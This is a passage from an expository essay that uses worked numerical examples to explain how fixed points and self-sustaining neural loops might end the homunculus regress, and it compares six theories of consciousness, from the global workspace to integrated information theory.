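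Paulson's *The Dottie Number* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the cosine has only one fixed point and that repeatedly taking the cosine of any real number leads to it. This happens because, after two presses of a calculator's cosine key, the display must lie between 0.54 and 1, and in that range each press reduces the distance between any two numbers by at least 15 per cent. Mathematicians at the University of Toronto state the general rule that if a function maps an interval into itself and always shrinks distances there by at least a fixed proportion, it has exactly one fixed point in that interval and repetition leads to it.

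Many functions don't behave this well. If we keep adding one, for example, we never settle on a number. But in *Eigenform*, the mathematician Louis Kauffman shows that we can always get a fixed point by imagining an infinite expression. If we draw one more box around an infinite nest of boxes, we have the same thing again. Similarly, if *J* is F(F(F(...))), then F(*J*) = *J*, whatever F does. Kauffman calls such a fixed point imaginary, since nobody can build the infinite nest. He finds it "enlightening and frustrating" that every recursion has a fixed point in this abstract sense.

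The homunculus regress also has a fixed point, because an infinite series of observers, each inside the one before, stays the same if we put it inside another observer. This infinite series is what we were trying to avoid, so satisfying *x* = f(*x*) isn't enough to end a regress. The fixed point also has to be a state that a finite thing can reach and stay in.

### Repeated observation

The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster (2003) applied fixed points to perception in an essay first presented in 1976. A creature's movements change what it senses, and what it senses changes its movements. Von Foerster wrote *obs* for everything the creature observes on one occasion and COORD for the operation that turns these observations into the next ones. The second observation is COORD(*obs*), the third is COORD(COORD(*obs*)), and so on. If the series settles, it settles on a fixed point, where *obs* =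 COORD(*obs*).

One of von Foerster's numerical examples is "divide by two and add one". Repeating this from 4 gives 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and repeating it from 1 gives 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Both sequences approach 2. He proposed that what we call objects are stable results of this kind. When someone turns a cup in her hands, for example, every movement changes her view of it, and the cup is whatever stays constant through the turning.

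He also showed that self-reference can have several solutions or none. Both "thirty-one" and "thirty-three" make "this sentence has ... letters" true, but no number word makes "this sentence is composed of ... letters" true.

This may explain why a creature that observes will find stable objects. It doesn't explain how the creature observes, because COORD stands for operations that the subject performs, and von Foerster doesn't say how it performs them. His definition of the self has the same gap: "I am the observed relation between myself and observing myself." In another essay in the same collection, he retells a Gregory Bateson dialogue in which a father tells his daughter that instinct explains anything you want it to. Von Foerster comments that something like that explains nothing. Fixed points may have a similar problem, because if every recursion has one, having one can't be what distinguishes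 an observer from a calculator.

### A unit that keeps itself going

Fixed points are more useful for explaining how a state lasts. Suppose some neurons stay active after the sound that excited them has stopped. If we say another part of the brain keeps them active, we have to ask what keeps that part in its state, and a small regress begins.

To see how a loop avoids this, consider a single unit that excites itself. Its activity *r* lies between 0 and 1, and *w* is the strength of its connection to itself. At each step, its activity changes as follows:

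next *r* = (*wr*)² / (1 + (*wr*)²)

Because of the squares, weak activity has very little effect, and the division keeps the result below 1. One fixed point is 0, since a silent unit stays silent. To find the others, we set next *r* equal to *r*, divide both sides by *r* and rearrange:

*r* = ½ (1 ± √(1 − 4/*w*²))

With *w* = 2.5, this gives 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8, the unit's input to itself is 2.5 × 0.8 = 2, and its output is 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8. With *w* below 2, the number under the square root is negative, so 0 is the only fixed point.

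| Step | *w* = 2.5, start at 0.3 | *w* = 2.5, start at 0.1 | *w* = 1.5, start at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The first column continues toward 0.8. That value is stable because each step reduces a small departure from it to about 40 per cent of its size. The fixed point at 0.2 is unstable because each step makes a small departure about 1.6 times as large. It is therefore a threshold, above which activity moves to 0.8 and below which it dies out. If the connection is too weak, as in the last column, even strong activity dies out.

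I chose these numbers for convenience, and the unit is an illustration, not a model of real neurons. If a brief input raises the unit's activity to 0.3 and then ends, the activity climbs to 0.8 by itself. If something then lowers it to 0.5, it returns to 0.8, so the unit needs no further part to hold the state. Some theories of consciousness rely on activity that sustains itself in roughly this way.

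### Causal loops and explanatory circles

The unit seems to be active because it is active, which sounds circular. The explanation would be circular if it consisted only of the equation *r* = f(*r*). With *w* = 2.5, both 0 and 0.8 satisfy that equation, so it doesn't explain why the unit is active rather than silent.

The unit's history explains why it stays active. It is active at step 6 because it was active at step 5, and so on back to step 0, when an outside input started it. The explanation consists entirely of that input, the strength of the connection and the rule for the next step, none of which is the lasting activity we wanted to explain. The causes form a loop only in that they pass through the same unit at successive times. In an explanatory circle, by contrast, a thing's having some feature is part of the explanation of why it has that feature.

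The loop also differs physically from the circle of borrowers. Anne can lend Breanna only the sugar she has, so passing the bag round never produces more. A neuron uses its own energy to produce each impulse, so activity can grow as it goes round the loop, as when it rises from 0.30 to 0.36.

The physicist Jochen Szangolies made a similar distinction in an online discussion of one of his essays. In the homunculus regress, the first step can't be completed until infinitely many others have been. He contrasted this with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The sound goes round repeatedly, but the loudspeaker can emit the first sound without waiting for the later ones. A computer program that calls itself before producing any output is more like the homunculus, because it never produces any.

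A causal loop is therefore harmless, but that alone doesn't make it an explanation of seeing. Suppose that at each step of a loop, one part of the brain observed what another part had just done. Such a loop would be possible, but we would still have to explain how either part observes anything. A loop ends the regress only if we can describe its steps without assuming the ability we are trying to explain.

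### Hofstadter's strange loop

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), and again in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), that the self is a loop in the brain. One of his analogies is a video camera pointed at the screen that displays its picture. *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind*, a review in Scientific American, describes the reviewer's attempt to do this with a webcam. A picture of the screen appeared on the screen, then another inside that one, until they formed a long corridor. Each inner picture only shows the screen as it was a moment earlier, so a camera, a cable and a screen are enough to produce what looks like a regress of observers.

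According to CDM, a website about music and visual technology, Hofstadter also put his hand in front of the camera and quickly took it away, and a trace of it kept pulsing on the screen with no further input. Like the self-exciting unit, the equipment turned a brief input into a lasting pattern. Video feedback illustrates how a pattern can last and how a picture can contain itself, but it doesn't explain observing, because neither the camera nor the screen sees the hand.

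Hofstadter thinks a self needs more than ordinary feedback. It needs a strange loop, which he defines as a "level-crossing feedback loop" and models on a 1931 proof by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel gave every formula in a formal system of arithmetic its own number, so that some statements about numbers are also statements about the system's formulas. One of them amounts to the claim that this very statement has no proof in the system. In the brain, according to Hofstadter, the lower level consists of neurons and the higher level of symbols, which are large patterns of activity that stand for things. He thinks humans have a rich enough supply of symbols to represent their own symbols at work, and that this produces the idea of "I".

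In a review of *I Am a Strange Loop*, the mathematical physicist Klaas Landsman (2007) explains that Hofstadter regards this "I" as an illusion, like the marble that people seem to feel when they squeeze a thick stack of envelopes. Hofstadter calls the "I" a "hallucination hallucinated by a hallucination". Taken literally, this explanation is circular, because a hallucination would have to exist before it could hallucinate anything. The phrase could also describe a causal loop in which the brain's symbol for itself affects the activity it stands for. That loop is possible, but the explanation then depends on how a pattern of neurons comes to stand for anything.

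Landsman objects that Hofstadter makes no effort to show how a brain could sustain the loop and cites no serious laboratory experiments in the book. He also doubts the analogy with Gödel. In Gödel's proof, the higher level refers back to the lowest one, the formal system, whereas in Hofstadter's account of the brain, symbols refer to other symbols, and most people think about their thoughts without knowing anything about their neurons. Hofstadter holds that the brain's physical structure is no more relevant to consciousness than the chemical composition of air molecules to music. That may be a good reason to leave out the chemistry, but Hofstadter doesn't explain how neurons carry symbols in the way we can explain how air carries music.

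In Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that self-reference doesn't explain consciousness. Gödel's statements refer to themselves and aren't conscious, and most of Deutsch's own conscious thoughts are not about himself. He thinks Hofstadter is closer to the truth in stressing that people can extend their stock of symbols without limit. That ability also lets a mind think about itself, but something can refer to itself without having it. Hofstadter could reply that Gödel's statements are static, whereas a brain is always changing in response to its own symbols. That reply would exclude the statements but still count the video camera pointed at its own screen as conscious, so he would have to rely on what the symbols mean, which the loop doesn't explain. Referring to oneself is also not enough for recognising oneself, as the Heidelberg philosophers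 argued.

### Machines that copy themselves

Szangolies begins with a different regress. In the seventeenth century, some naturalists thought that an organism reproduces because it contains a tiny, fully formed copy of itself. For the offspring to reproduce, the copy would have to contain a still smaller copy, and so on. In the middle of the twentieth century, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce without containing any copy of itself. The machine carries a description, which it uses in two ways:

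1. One part follows the description as a set of instructions and builds a new machine.
2. Another part copies the description without following it.
3. A third part makes the first two work in turn and puts the copied description into the new machine.

If the description covers these three parts, the machine builds another machine like itself, with its own description. The description doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because the machine simply copies it. Cells do something similar with DNA, which they both copy and use as instructions for making proteins.

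The same trick works with an English sentence. Suppose someone follows this instruction:

Write two copies of the following, the second in quotation marks: "Write two copies of the following, the second in quotation marks:"

She writes exactly what she was given. The words appear once as an instruction and once as a quotation, so the text reproduces itself without endlessly nested quotations. Szangolies describes self-reproduction as a fixed point of the building operation, since its output is the same as its input.

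Szangolies applies this to the mind by supposing that the brain contains patterns that copy themselves as von Neumann's machines do. The senses set up conditions in the brain that favour some patterns over others, much as a habitat favours some animals over others. The patterns that survive carry information about the surroundings, because the surroundings shaped them. They can also use this information to build their copies and to guide what the organism does. Szangolies says such a pattern is "like a picture that can look at itself", so it needs no separate viewer. On this account, when someone in a dark room takes a jacket for a stranger and then realises her mistake, one pattern dominates at first and another then replaces it.

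Selection could easily reintroduce the homunculus. When a commenter suggested that the brain selects the patterns that best match the outside world, Szangolies answered that whatever judged the match would already need the information that the pattern was meant to acquire. His own proposal needs no judge because the patterns thrive or die out depending on the conditions they meet.

Von Neumann's machine ends the regress of copies because it reproduces by building from instructions and copying a description, and neither step is itself reproduction. The solution therefore needs both the loop and the division of labour that Attneave and Dennett recommended. For it to work for seeing, the looking in "a picture that can look at itself" must also consist of simpler steps. In Szangolies's theory, a pattern shapes its copy and the organism's behaviour, and these steps seem mechanical enough. It is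 less clear that they make the pattern *about* a jacket, but they do give us something to test. Szangolies says that his theory concerns how mental states can be about things, not what it is like to be in them, which will probably require entirely new tools to explain.

*Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) draws a bolder conclusion from self-reproducing text. It describes a computer program that prints its own code using two strings that refer to each other, and proposes that an observer could likewise consist of two halves that observe each other. The strings succeed because each does something simpler than printing the whole program. But if each half of the observer really observes the other, we still have to explain how, and neither half can supply the explanation because its own observing needs explaining too. If "observe" means only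 that each half changes the other's state, the loop is as harmless as the self-exciting unit. The proposal then needs a further argument that such changes amount to observing.

### A loop that makes sense of its input

In *Towards a theory of consciousness*, Lőrincz and Szirtes propose a loop that is closer to how a brain might work. In their view, the regress begins when we assume that a representation inside the brain has to make sense to an interpreter. They propose that the input has to make sense instead, which it does if the system has met similar inputs before and its internal representation can regenerate this one.

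In their system, the representation generates a reconstruction of the input. Another part subtracts the reconstruction from the input. The difference, or error, changes the representation, which then generates a new reconstruction. For example, suppose the input is 10 and the representation is a number that the system doubles to make its reconstruction. If the representation starts at 1, the reconstruction is 2 and the error is 8. If the representation changes by 0.3 for each unit of error, it goes to 3.4, 4.36 and 4.74, and approaches 5. At 5, the reconstruction is exactly 10, so the error is zero and the representation stops changing.

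This is a fixed point that a finite system can reach, so the series of interpreters never starts. Whether it does depends on the strength of the correction. If the representation changed by 1.2 for each unit of error, it would jump from 1 to 10.6, then to −2.84, and the swings would keep growing. Lőrincz and Szirtes say that this turns the homunculus fallacy into a problem of stability and convergence, which engineers know how to study.

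With a correction of exactly 0.5, the representation would go straight from 1 to 5. Lőrincz and Szirtes expect learning to tune the system in this way, so that it reconstructs familiar inputs faster than new ones. Ideally it needs no repetition, and they note that it then works much like a one-way pass. This is odd if the loop itself does the interpreting, because the system repeats the loop least for the inputs that make the most sense.

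They mapped their model onto the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the areas around it. The model predicted that cells holding the internal representation would keep firing after their input stopped. Other researchers then found such firing in the deep layers of the entorhinal cortex, where the model places the representation, while activity in the upper layers stopped on its own. This supports the model as an account of how these areas store information. It is weaker evidence that the areas interpret anything, since cells could keep firing for many other reasons.

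Of these proposals, Lőrincz and Szirtes's comes closest to explaining an ability that seemed to need an observer, because subtracting, correcting and regenerating are all simple operations. But regenerating an input may not be enough to make sense of it. A program can learn from many examples to compress a picture of a dog into a short code and rebuild the picture from that code. It meets both of their conditions, but few people would say that it sees the dog or even knows that the picture shows one. Lőrincz and Szirtes could add that the representation also has to guide what the system does, as Szangolies requires of his patterns, which would bring them closer to explaining access. They write that resolving the fallacy will not explain consciousness and may not even be on the right track.

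## Which theories rest consciousness on self-sustaining brain activity?

Some theorists have proposed loops to explain consciousness, which Lőrincz and Szirtes did not expect their own loop to do. On these theories, a person is conscious because activity in her brain keeps itself going in a particular way, and nothing else in her has to watch it. To judge such a theory, we need to know what keeps the activity going, what takes over the roles of the inner observer and decider, and what evidence would count against it.

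### A membrane of linked loops

Ravuri (2011), in *Foundations for Understanding and Building Conscious Systems using Stable Parallel Looped Dynamics*, addresses the regress. If something in the brain lets us perceive and decide, he asks, what tells it to do so? He thinks the question seems unanswerable because we expect the answer to be a structure, whether in one place or several. But the brain's wiring is much the same in deep sleep as in waking life, so wiring alone can't make anyone conscious. He concludes that consciousness is a state that the brain's activity can enter and leave. In this state, many loops of neurons excite one another and form a connected whole, which he calls a membrane. The person stays conscious until the membrane tears.

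Ravuri builds the membrane from what he calls fixed sets. He loosely defines a truth as anything that stays much the same for a while and under many changes of circumstance. A table is a truth in this sense because it stays the same table as we walk round it. Its counterpart in the brain must also stay the same, and he thinks the best candidate is activity that loops round a closed path of neurons. Suppose seeing the table from the front starts loops 1, 2, 3 and 4, seeing it from the left starts 1, 2 and 5, and seeing it from above starts 1, 2 and 6. Loops 1 and 2, which every view starts, are the table's fixed set. Recognising the table is just those loops starting, so nothing has to compare the views. Fixed sets can also grow out of other fixed sets, as with the word "table" or the number five.

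Loops that excite one another last longer than isolated ones. The self-exciting unit described earlier went silent when its connection to itself was 1.5, but two equally active such units that also excite each other with strength 1 behave like a unit with a self-connection of 2.5, and can stay active. Ravuri thinks that as a child's experience links more and more fixed sets, a glance or a thought eventually sets off enough loops to keep the whole web active. The web turns the eyes, the new input changes which loops are active, and those loops turn the eyes again. So in his account, the membrane looks at both the scene and itself.

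Ravuri's account of recognition needs no observer, since the table's loops either start or don't. His account of action is less detailed. Someone who sees a cake and remembers her diet could reach for it or leave it, and he describes no competition or gate that would determine which she does. He leaves free will to later papers.

Ravuri claims that the membrane not only ends the regress but also provides a necessary and sufficient condition for consciousness, which he says other theories lack. Such a condition would hold whenever consciousness occurs and only then, so we could find out whether an infant, an animal or a machine is conscious by checking for a membrane. He offers proofs in two stages. He first argues that a system is minimally conscious if and only if it knows at least one truth, and then that knowing anything consists in having a membrane and a path of activity that leads to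 the membrane without a break in prediction. For example, someone who hears "I like to eat pizza tonight" can always think of some way for the sentence to go on, but with "pizza to like I tonight eat", she runs out of continuations at the second word.

Ravuri's proof of the first stage is a list of examples. Waking adults know many things, and he names seven states, including coma, deep sleep, sleepwalking and being newborn, in which he says people know nothing. But anyone who doubts the claim will doubt some of the examples. A newborn baby, for instance, may well know that something hurts. He then extends the claim from human adults to all other systems by treating it as a definition, but a definition can't show that a machine that satisfies it feels anything.

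The second proof has a similar weakness. To show that knowing requires a membrane, Ravuri says that it would be "illogical" to credit an infant with knowledge before the membrane has formed, which assumes the conclusion. To show the converse, he argues that machines and mathematical arguments, like sentences, consist of parts in a suitable order, and that what holds for sentences therefore holds for every event. This analogy is a reason to look for the same mechanism in other cases, but it doesn't prove that the mechanism is there.

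The membrane could still be a good hypothesis if researchers could detect it. Ravuri proposes gamma waves, electrical rhythms above 30 cycles a second, as a marker, reasoning that faster rhythms mean more active fixed sets. The idea that consciousness is uniquely associated with gamma rhythms of around 40 cycles a second has since fallen out of favour because of the evidence against it (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025, *Consciousness science*). Without another marker, nobody can check whether an unconscious person lacks a membrane.

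### Re-entry and the dynamic core

In the late 1970s, the biologist Gerald Edelman proposed that areas of the cortex coordinate their work through re-entry. *Reentry* (Edelman and Gally, 2013) defines this as the ongoing exchange of signals in both directions along fibres that link brain areas. This exchange allows many areas to act together without any one area collecting the results.

Edelman and Giulio Tononi made this the basis of their dynamic core hypothesis of 1998. According to the later review *Consciousness and complexity*, they started from two features that people can notice in their own experience. Each experience is unified, and each differs from a vast number of others the person might have had instead. They inferred that the neurons responsible must form a similarly unified and varied group.

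There is a trade-off between these requirements. Ten switches that flip independently can form 1,024 patterns, but no switch affects another. If we wire them to flip together, they act as one but have only two patterns. Tononi and Edelman looked for something between these extremes, with parts that affect one another and still produce many different patterns. Activity alone is not enough for this, and it doesn't seem to be enough for consciousness either. The neurologist Melanie Boly gives two examples in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a public debate between proponents of leading theories. Neurons keep firing in deep sleep, and in a generalised seizure they fire as hard as they can and in synchrony, yet people lose consciousness in both. The seizure is awkward for Ravuri's account too, because linking loops by excitation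 can make activity last without making it varied.

*On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* describes the dynamic core as a group of neurons that interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain over periods of hundreds of milliseconds. In less than a second, the core has to settle on one global pattern out of a very large repertoire. According to *Sleep Neuroimaging and Models of Consciousness*, the core is called "dynamic" because the brain areas in it change. The paper adds that people can remain conscious after local damage to the cortex and thalamus, where the core is supposed to be.

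The core doesn't display anything to an observer, since a neuron contributes to an experience by belonging to the core at the time. The nearest thing to a decider is whatever selects one pattern from the repertoire. Competition between groups of neurons could do that, but the conditions on the core don't include a mechanism for it. Finding neurons that contributed to an experience without interacting with the core would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, as would finding a unified and varied core in someone who was deeply unconscious.

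### Recurrent processing

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme locates experience in a smaller loop. *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (Lamme, 2020) describes experiments in which monkeys looked at a square made of short lines on a background of lines that ran in another direction. Neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, at first responded identically to lines in the square and lines in the background, but slightly later responded more strongly to those in the square. The early response remained but the later difference disappeared when the monkeys were under anaesthesia, and also when a waking monkey failed to see the square.

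The small patch of the scene that a neuron covers doesn't contain enough information to determine whether a line belongs to the square. In the debate, Lamme says that lesion experiments in monkeys confirmed that the later difference comes from feedback. In his account, signals first sweep forward and the brain extracts features such as colour and motion, which takes about a tenth of a second. The person need not be aware of any of this, even if the sweep continues to areas at the front of the brain that prepare movements. Meanwhile, higher visual areas begin to send signals back to lower ones, and Lamme thinks this local exchange is enough for experience. When the exchange spreads to frontal regions, the person can also attend to what she sees, remember it and talk about it.

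Neurons that detect faces respond even to faces that a person doesn't see. Lamme proposes that she sees a face when those neurons interact with lower areas that register its shape and colour. He holds that this interaction produces a unified percept, so nothing else has to assemble the results for an observer. The theory has no special place for a decider, and doesn't need one if the forward sweep can prepare or stop an action without awareness.

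Lamme has to accept that people see things they sincerely deny seeing. In a well-known type of experiment, people who are busy with another task fail to notice a gorilla walking through the scene. Lamme thinks they experience the gorilla but don't attend to it or store it. He cites change blindness experiments in which people look at an array of objects, the array vanishes, and another appears with one object changed. If a cue marks the place of the change after the first array vanishes and before the second appears, people can identify the object that was replaced. So they must have kept a detailed record of the first array, but they may not have experienced all of it. Stanislas Dehaene, who defends the workspace theory, points out that a cue can make a weak, otherwise invisible stimulus conscious hundreds of milliseconds after it appeared. The cue in Lamme's example might likewise make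 part of an unconscious record conscious.

*A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* states the philosopher's version of the theory, that a system is conscious if and only if it has recurrent processing. The claim that any system with recurrent processing is conscious is too strong. Lamme notes that neurons in the spinal cord form loops, and that some loops probably remain active in deep unconsciousness. He calls this the missing ingredient problem in *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018). Until someone specifies which loops count, a defender of the theory can say that any unconscious loop is the wrong kind.

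The second half is easier to test, because a single clear case of seeing without feedback would refute it. Lamme no longer requires the feedback to reach the primary visual cortex. The rival account in *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* attributes visual experience to the forward signal and holds that feedback serves thought. A brain-stimulation study, *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness*, found that conscious detection depended heavily on early activity. A defender of Lamme can answer that the later feedback needs the early signal as its input.

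### Does a broadcast need an audience?

According to global workspace theory, local exchange is not enough for consciousness. Cleeremans and colleagues explain that, on this view, the brain's specialised systems work unconsciously, and a content becomes conscious when a workspace makes it available to all of them. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the first version, drawing on computer programs in which specialised units share their results through a common "blackboard". Dehaene and his colleagues developed it into a theory about neurons with long fibres that connect distant parts of the cortex, especially at the front and sides of the head.

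Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux simulated such a network in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (2005). Every stimulus, however brief, produced a pulse of activity in the two areas nearest the input. If the stimulus lasted longer than a threshold, activity also spread to two higher areas, which sent signals back, and the whole network entered a long-lasting reverberating state. They called this sudden self-amplification "ignition". Only some neurons ignited. These all coded for the same content, and they inhibited neurons that coded for rival content.

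The workspace neurons boost the sensory neurons that feed them, which in turn help keep the workspace active. That is why a picture shown very briefly can stay in mind long after it has gone from the screen. Ignition can also start without any stimulus, as when someone recalls a holiday with her eyes closed.

The theory's account of access doesn't need a listener, although the word "broadcast" suggests one. The receivers are systems for memory, evaluation, speech and action, and each does something limited with the signal. The speech system turns it into words, for example, and the memory system stores it. None of them has to understand the broadcast as a whole. We could say instead that one pattern of activity affects many systems at once, and the theory would still explain how a person can name, remember and act on what she sees.

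Experience is harder to explain. *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* quotes Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who "postulate" that global availability is what we subjectively experience as a conscious state. Because they identify experience with availability, they don't have to say that a content is felt because the receiving systems notice it, which would make each receiver a small observer. But the identification doesn't explain why availability should feel like anything.

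In the workspace theory, crossing the ignition threshold gives a content effects throughout the brain that it would otherwise lack. The theory therefore gives the brain a use for a line that contents cross on becoming conscious, which Dennett and Kinsbourne argue it does not have. It would then make sense to ask whether, in the colour illusion, a stationary red spot ignited the workspace before the moving spot did, and the question could have an answer without an inner viewer. Dennett could reply that ignition takes time to spread, so within a fraction of a second there may still be no exact moment at which the content became conscious.

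Rival contents inhibit one another, which takes the place of a decider. The assembly that ignites blocks the others, which have to wait or fade. Attention influences the outcome by amplifying some contents, so the theory still needs an account of what directs attention. Learned gates like those in working memory models are one candidate.

Dehaene says the theory would be in serious difficulty if someone experienced two incompatible contents at once. Mudrik and colleagues add that several active assemblies can coexist in the prefrontal cortex, so the theory needs to specify which of them is conscious. Dehaene also accepts that the right organisation would make a machine conscious. His example is a phone whose apps, unlike today's, could exchange information flexibly to reach a goal.

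### A system that exists for itself

Tononi later developed the dynamic core into integrated information theory, which starts from experience to work out what a physical system would have to be like to account for it. On this theory, every experience exists for itself, is specific and unified, and has definite limits and an internal structure. Theorists then look for a physical counterpart of each of these five properties, defined by the power of a system's parts to affect one another.

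The counterpart of unity is the easiest to illustrate. Suppose two units copy each other, so that each takes the other's last state. If we replace the signals between them with random noise, we can no longer predict what either will do, so the pair does something its members don't do separately. If each unit copies only itself, cutting the pair in two this way makes no difference. In a one-way chain, the first unit affects the second but not the reverse, so a cut that blocks only signals from the second to the first also makes no difference. The quantity Φ (phi) measures how much a system loses under the cut that affects it least. It is above zero for the pair that copy each other and zero for the other two systems.

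For a system to "exist for itself", its parts have to make a difference to one another, whether or not anyone outside measures it. The system doesn't have to watch itself. This would also answer Searle's objection that a computation needs a user, much as the example of the kitchen scales did. Tononi and his colleagues identify an experience with the system's complete structure of causes and effects. Nothing inside the system receives this structure, so the theory has no observer who could start the regress.

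The theory's explanation of experience depends entirely on the identity, which is less well supported than the mathematics makes it seem. Even if every experience is unified, not everything unified in the corresponding physical sense need be an experience. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theory implies large grids of simple units could be highly conscious. Boly counts grids in the theory's favour, because much of the back of the cortex has a grid-like arrangement that she thinks explains why space feels extended.

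Integrated information theory rests consciousness on neurons' readiness to affect one another, not on self-sustaining activity. A silent neuron that could fire therefore contributes to the experience, and a change in connections should alter the experience even if activity stays the same. The theory contains no decider, because it treats an experience as a structure, not a process. It also allows other systems to recognise and choose without experience. A self-driving car could identify everything on the road without experiencing any of it, even if its software shared information in the way Dehaene thinks would make a phone conscious.

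Boly says the theory would face a serious challenge if a good approximation of Φ were higher in a seizure than in waking life, or higher among molecules than among neurons. Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a whole brain, and researchers have so far relied on indirect measures that also fit other theories.

### Signals that regenerate themselves

Cariani and Baker (2026), in *Organizational closure through regenerative signaling as a possible basis for conscious awareness*, propose that awareness depends on brain activity that continually renews itself. They compare the brain to a living cell, which stays alive by continually rebuilding the parts that carry out the rebuilding. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. On Cariani and Baker's account, a conscious brain does the same with signals, which they take to be trains of nerve impulses. A signal travels round a loop of neurons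 and comes back in a form that can set off the same signal again. The network then has organisational closure, meaning that the processes that keep it going depend on one another.

Their first hypothesis is that awareness requires closure of this type. The loop must complete at least one circuit, because that returns it to its starting state and allows the cycle to repeat. They accept most of the workspace theory, but they compare ignition to starting an engine. Awareness depends on continued regeneration after ignition, just as a car's movement depends on the engine continuing to run. The signals that the brain is regenerating at a given moment determine what the person is aware of.

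How long a signal lasts in a loop depends on how much of its strength the loop returns on each pass. If the loop returns 90 per cent, about 35 per cent of the original strength is left after ten passes. If it returns 110 per cent, the signal is about 2.6 times as strong after ten, unless something limits its growth first. Cariani and Baker suggest that local loops normally return slightly less than they receive, so most signals die out quickly. When a person takes up a task, the basal ganglia stop inhibiting the relevant loops, which then return more than they receive. Signals in the wider network can then strengthen local signals that resemble them.

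The same mechanism also replaces the decider, because the loops it releases determine which signals survive. As in the working memory models, the gate can do this mechanically. Cariani and Baker say that the choice of loops depends on the current goal, but they don't explain how a goal comes to control the gate.

Their second hypothesis concerns what happens when awareness stops. Cariani and Baker think that anaesthetics can abolish awareness by disturbing the coordination between brain areas or by scrambling the signals themselves, as well as by making neurons fire less, which is the mechanism many accounts of general anaesthesia assume. They note that at least one anaesthetic, chloralose, increases firing in groups of neurons that researchers consider critical.

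A scrambled signal could fail even if the firing rate stayed the same. Suppose a neuron fires with gaps of 10, 30, 10 and 30 milliseconds, and the next stage of its loop responds only to this rhythm. If a drug evened out the gaps to 20 milliseconds, the neuron would fire just as often, but the next stage wouldn't respond and the signal would stop there. If the brain instead distinguishes contents by which neurons fire faster than others, a drug could disrupt that pattern without changing the average firing rate. Cariani and Baker favour codes based on timing, but say that both hypotheses hold whichever code the brain uses.

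Their most specific evidence comes from nerve fibres that are briefly easier to excite again at a certain point after firing, which could help a pattern of activity reproduce itself. Anaesthetic gases abolish this phase at surgical doses. However, the measurements come from the sciatic nerve, in the leg. They show that anaesthetics can disturb the timing of nerve impulses, but not that this disturbance stops signals from circulating in the brain or causes patients to lose awareness.

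The two hypotheses together are harder to refute than the first alone. If researchers found an unconscious person whose loops were still active, Cariani and Baker could say that the signals were scrambled and the loops were regenerating nothing meaningful. This may be true of a seizure, but unless we know independently what counts as an intact signal, they could say the same of any apparent counterexample. They recognise the problem and propose using signals that are easy to identify. People would hear, feel or see a simple rhythm of between half a beat and ten beats a second, and researchers would look for the same rhythm in different brain areas during waking, sleep and anaesthesia. Awareness of a rhythm that no area regenerated would count against the first hypothesis. The second would be in doubt if anaesthetics abolished awareness but left the rhythm circulating intact.

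The paper is also inconsistent about regeneration. The first hypothesis makes it necessary for awareness, but a later passage calls it necessary and sufficient. Cariani and Baker infer that, if their hypothesis holds up in humans, every animal whose nervous system regenerates signals in loops has some degree of awareness. That inference requires regeneration to be sufficient, because a merely necessary condition can only rule out awareness in animals that lack it. If they intend the stronger claim, they face Lamme's problem of loops in the spinal cord. They could answer that such loops don't regenerate signals, but nobody has yet shown this.

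Cariani and Baker don't explain why regenerated signals should come with experience, and they doubt that science can answer the question. They think awareness has no function of its own, although the neural organisation that produces it also supports short-term memory. They allow that an artificial system might be aware if it had physical loops that regenerated signals, but perhaps not if it only simulated them on a computer. Unlike proponents of integrated information theory, they think that awareness is either present or absent, and that maintaining a single distinction is enough for it.

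The table compares the six theories.

| Theory | What keeps the activity going | In place of the observer | In place of the decider | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Linked loops that excite one another | The membrane, whose fixed sets start when familiar things appear | Control actions that the membrane triggers; no account of choice between them | A membrane in an unconscious person, or consciousness without one; no reliable marker yet |
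| Dynamic core | Two-way exchange between areas | Membership of a unified, varied cluster | Selection of one pattern from many, by an unspecified mechanism | Experience that depends on neurons outside the core, or a core in deep unconsciousness |
| Recurrent processing | Signals between higher and lower sensory areas | Grouping of features by the exchange itself | Nothing special; actions can begin without awareness | Clear seeing without feedback, or the right type of feedback without seeing |
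| Global workspace | Mutual amplification after ignition | Many specialised systems that use the same content | Inhibition of rival contents, with help from attention | Two incompatible conscious contents at once |
| Integrated information | Nothing; readiness to interact is enough | A structure of causes and effects, identified with the experience | None | Higher Φ in a seizure than in waking life, or among molecules than among neurons |
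| Signal regeneration | Signals that renew themselves in loops | The set of signals under regeneration | Gates that release some loops from inhibition | Awareness of a signal that no loop regenerates; anaesthesia that leaves signals and loops intact |

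## Can a system organise itself without a controller?

The dynamic core settles on one pattern of activity out of a vast number, but its proponents don't say what selects the pattern. In some physical systems, a pattern forms without anything selecting it. When the power feeding a laser passes a threshold, its atoms stop emitting light waves haphazardly and start emitting them in step. No atom directs the others, and the power supply provides only energy. The physicist Hermann Haken developed a general theory of self-organisation, in which a pattern forms through the interactions of a system's parts, and called it synergetics. Kelso (2016), in *On the Self-Organizing Origins of Agency*, stresses that such a system needs neither specific orders from outside nor a "homunculus-like agent or program inside".

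### Two fingers

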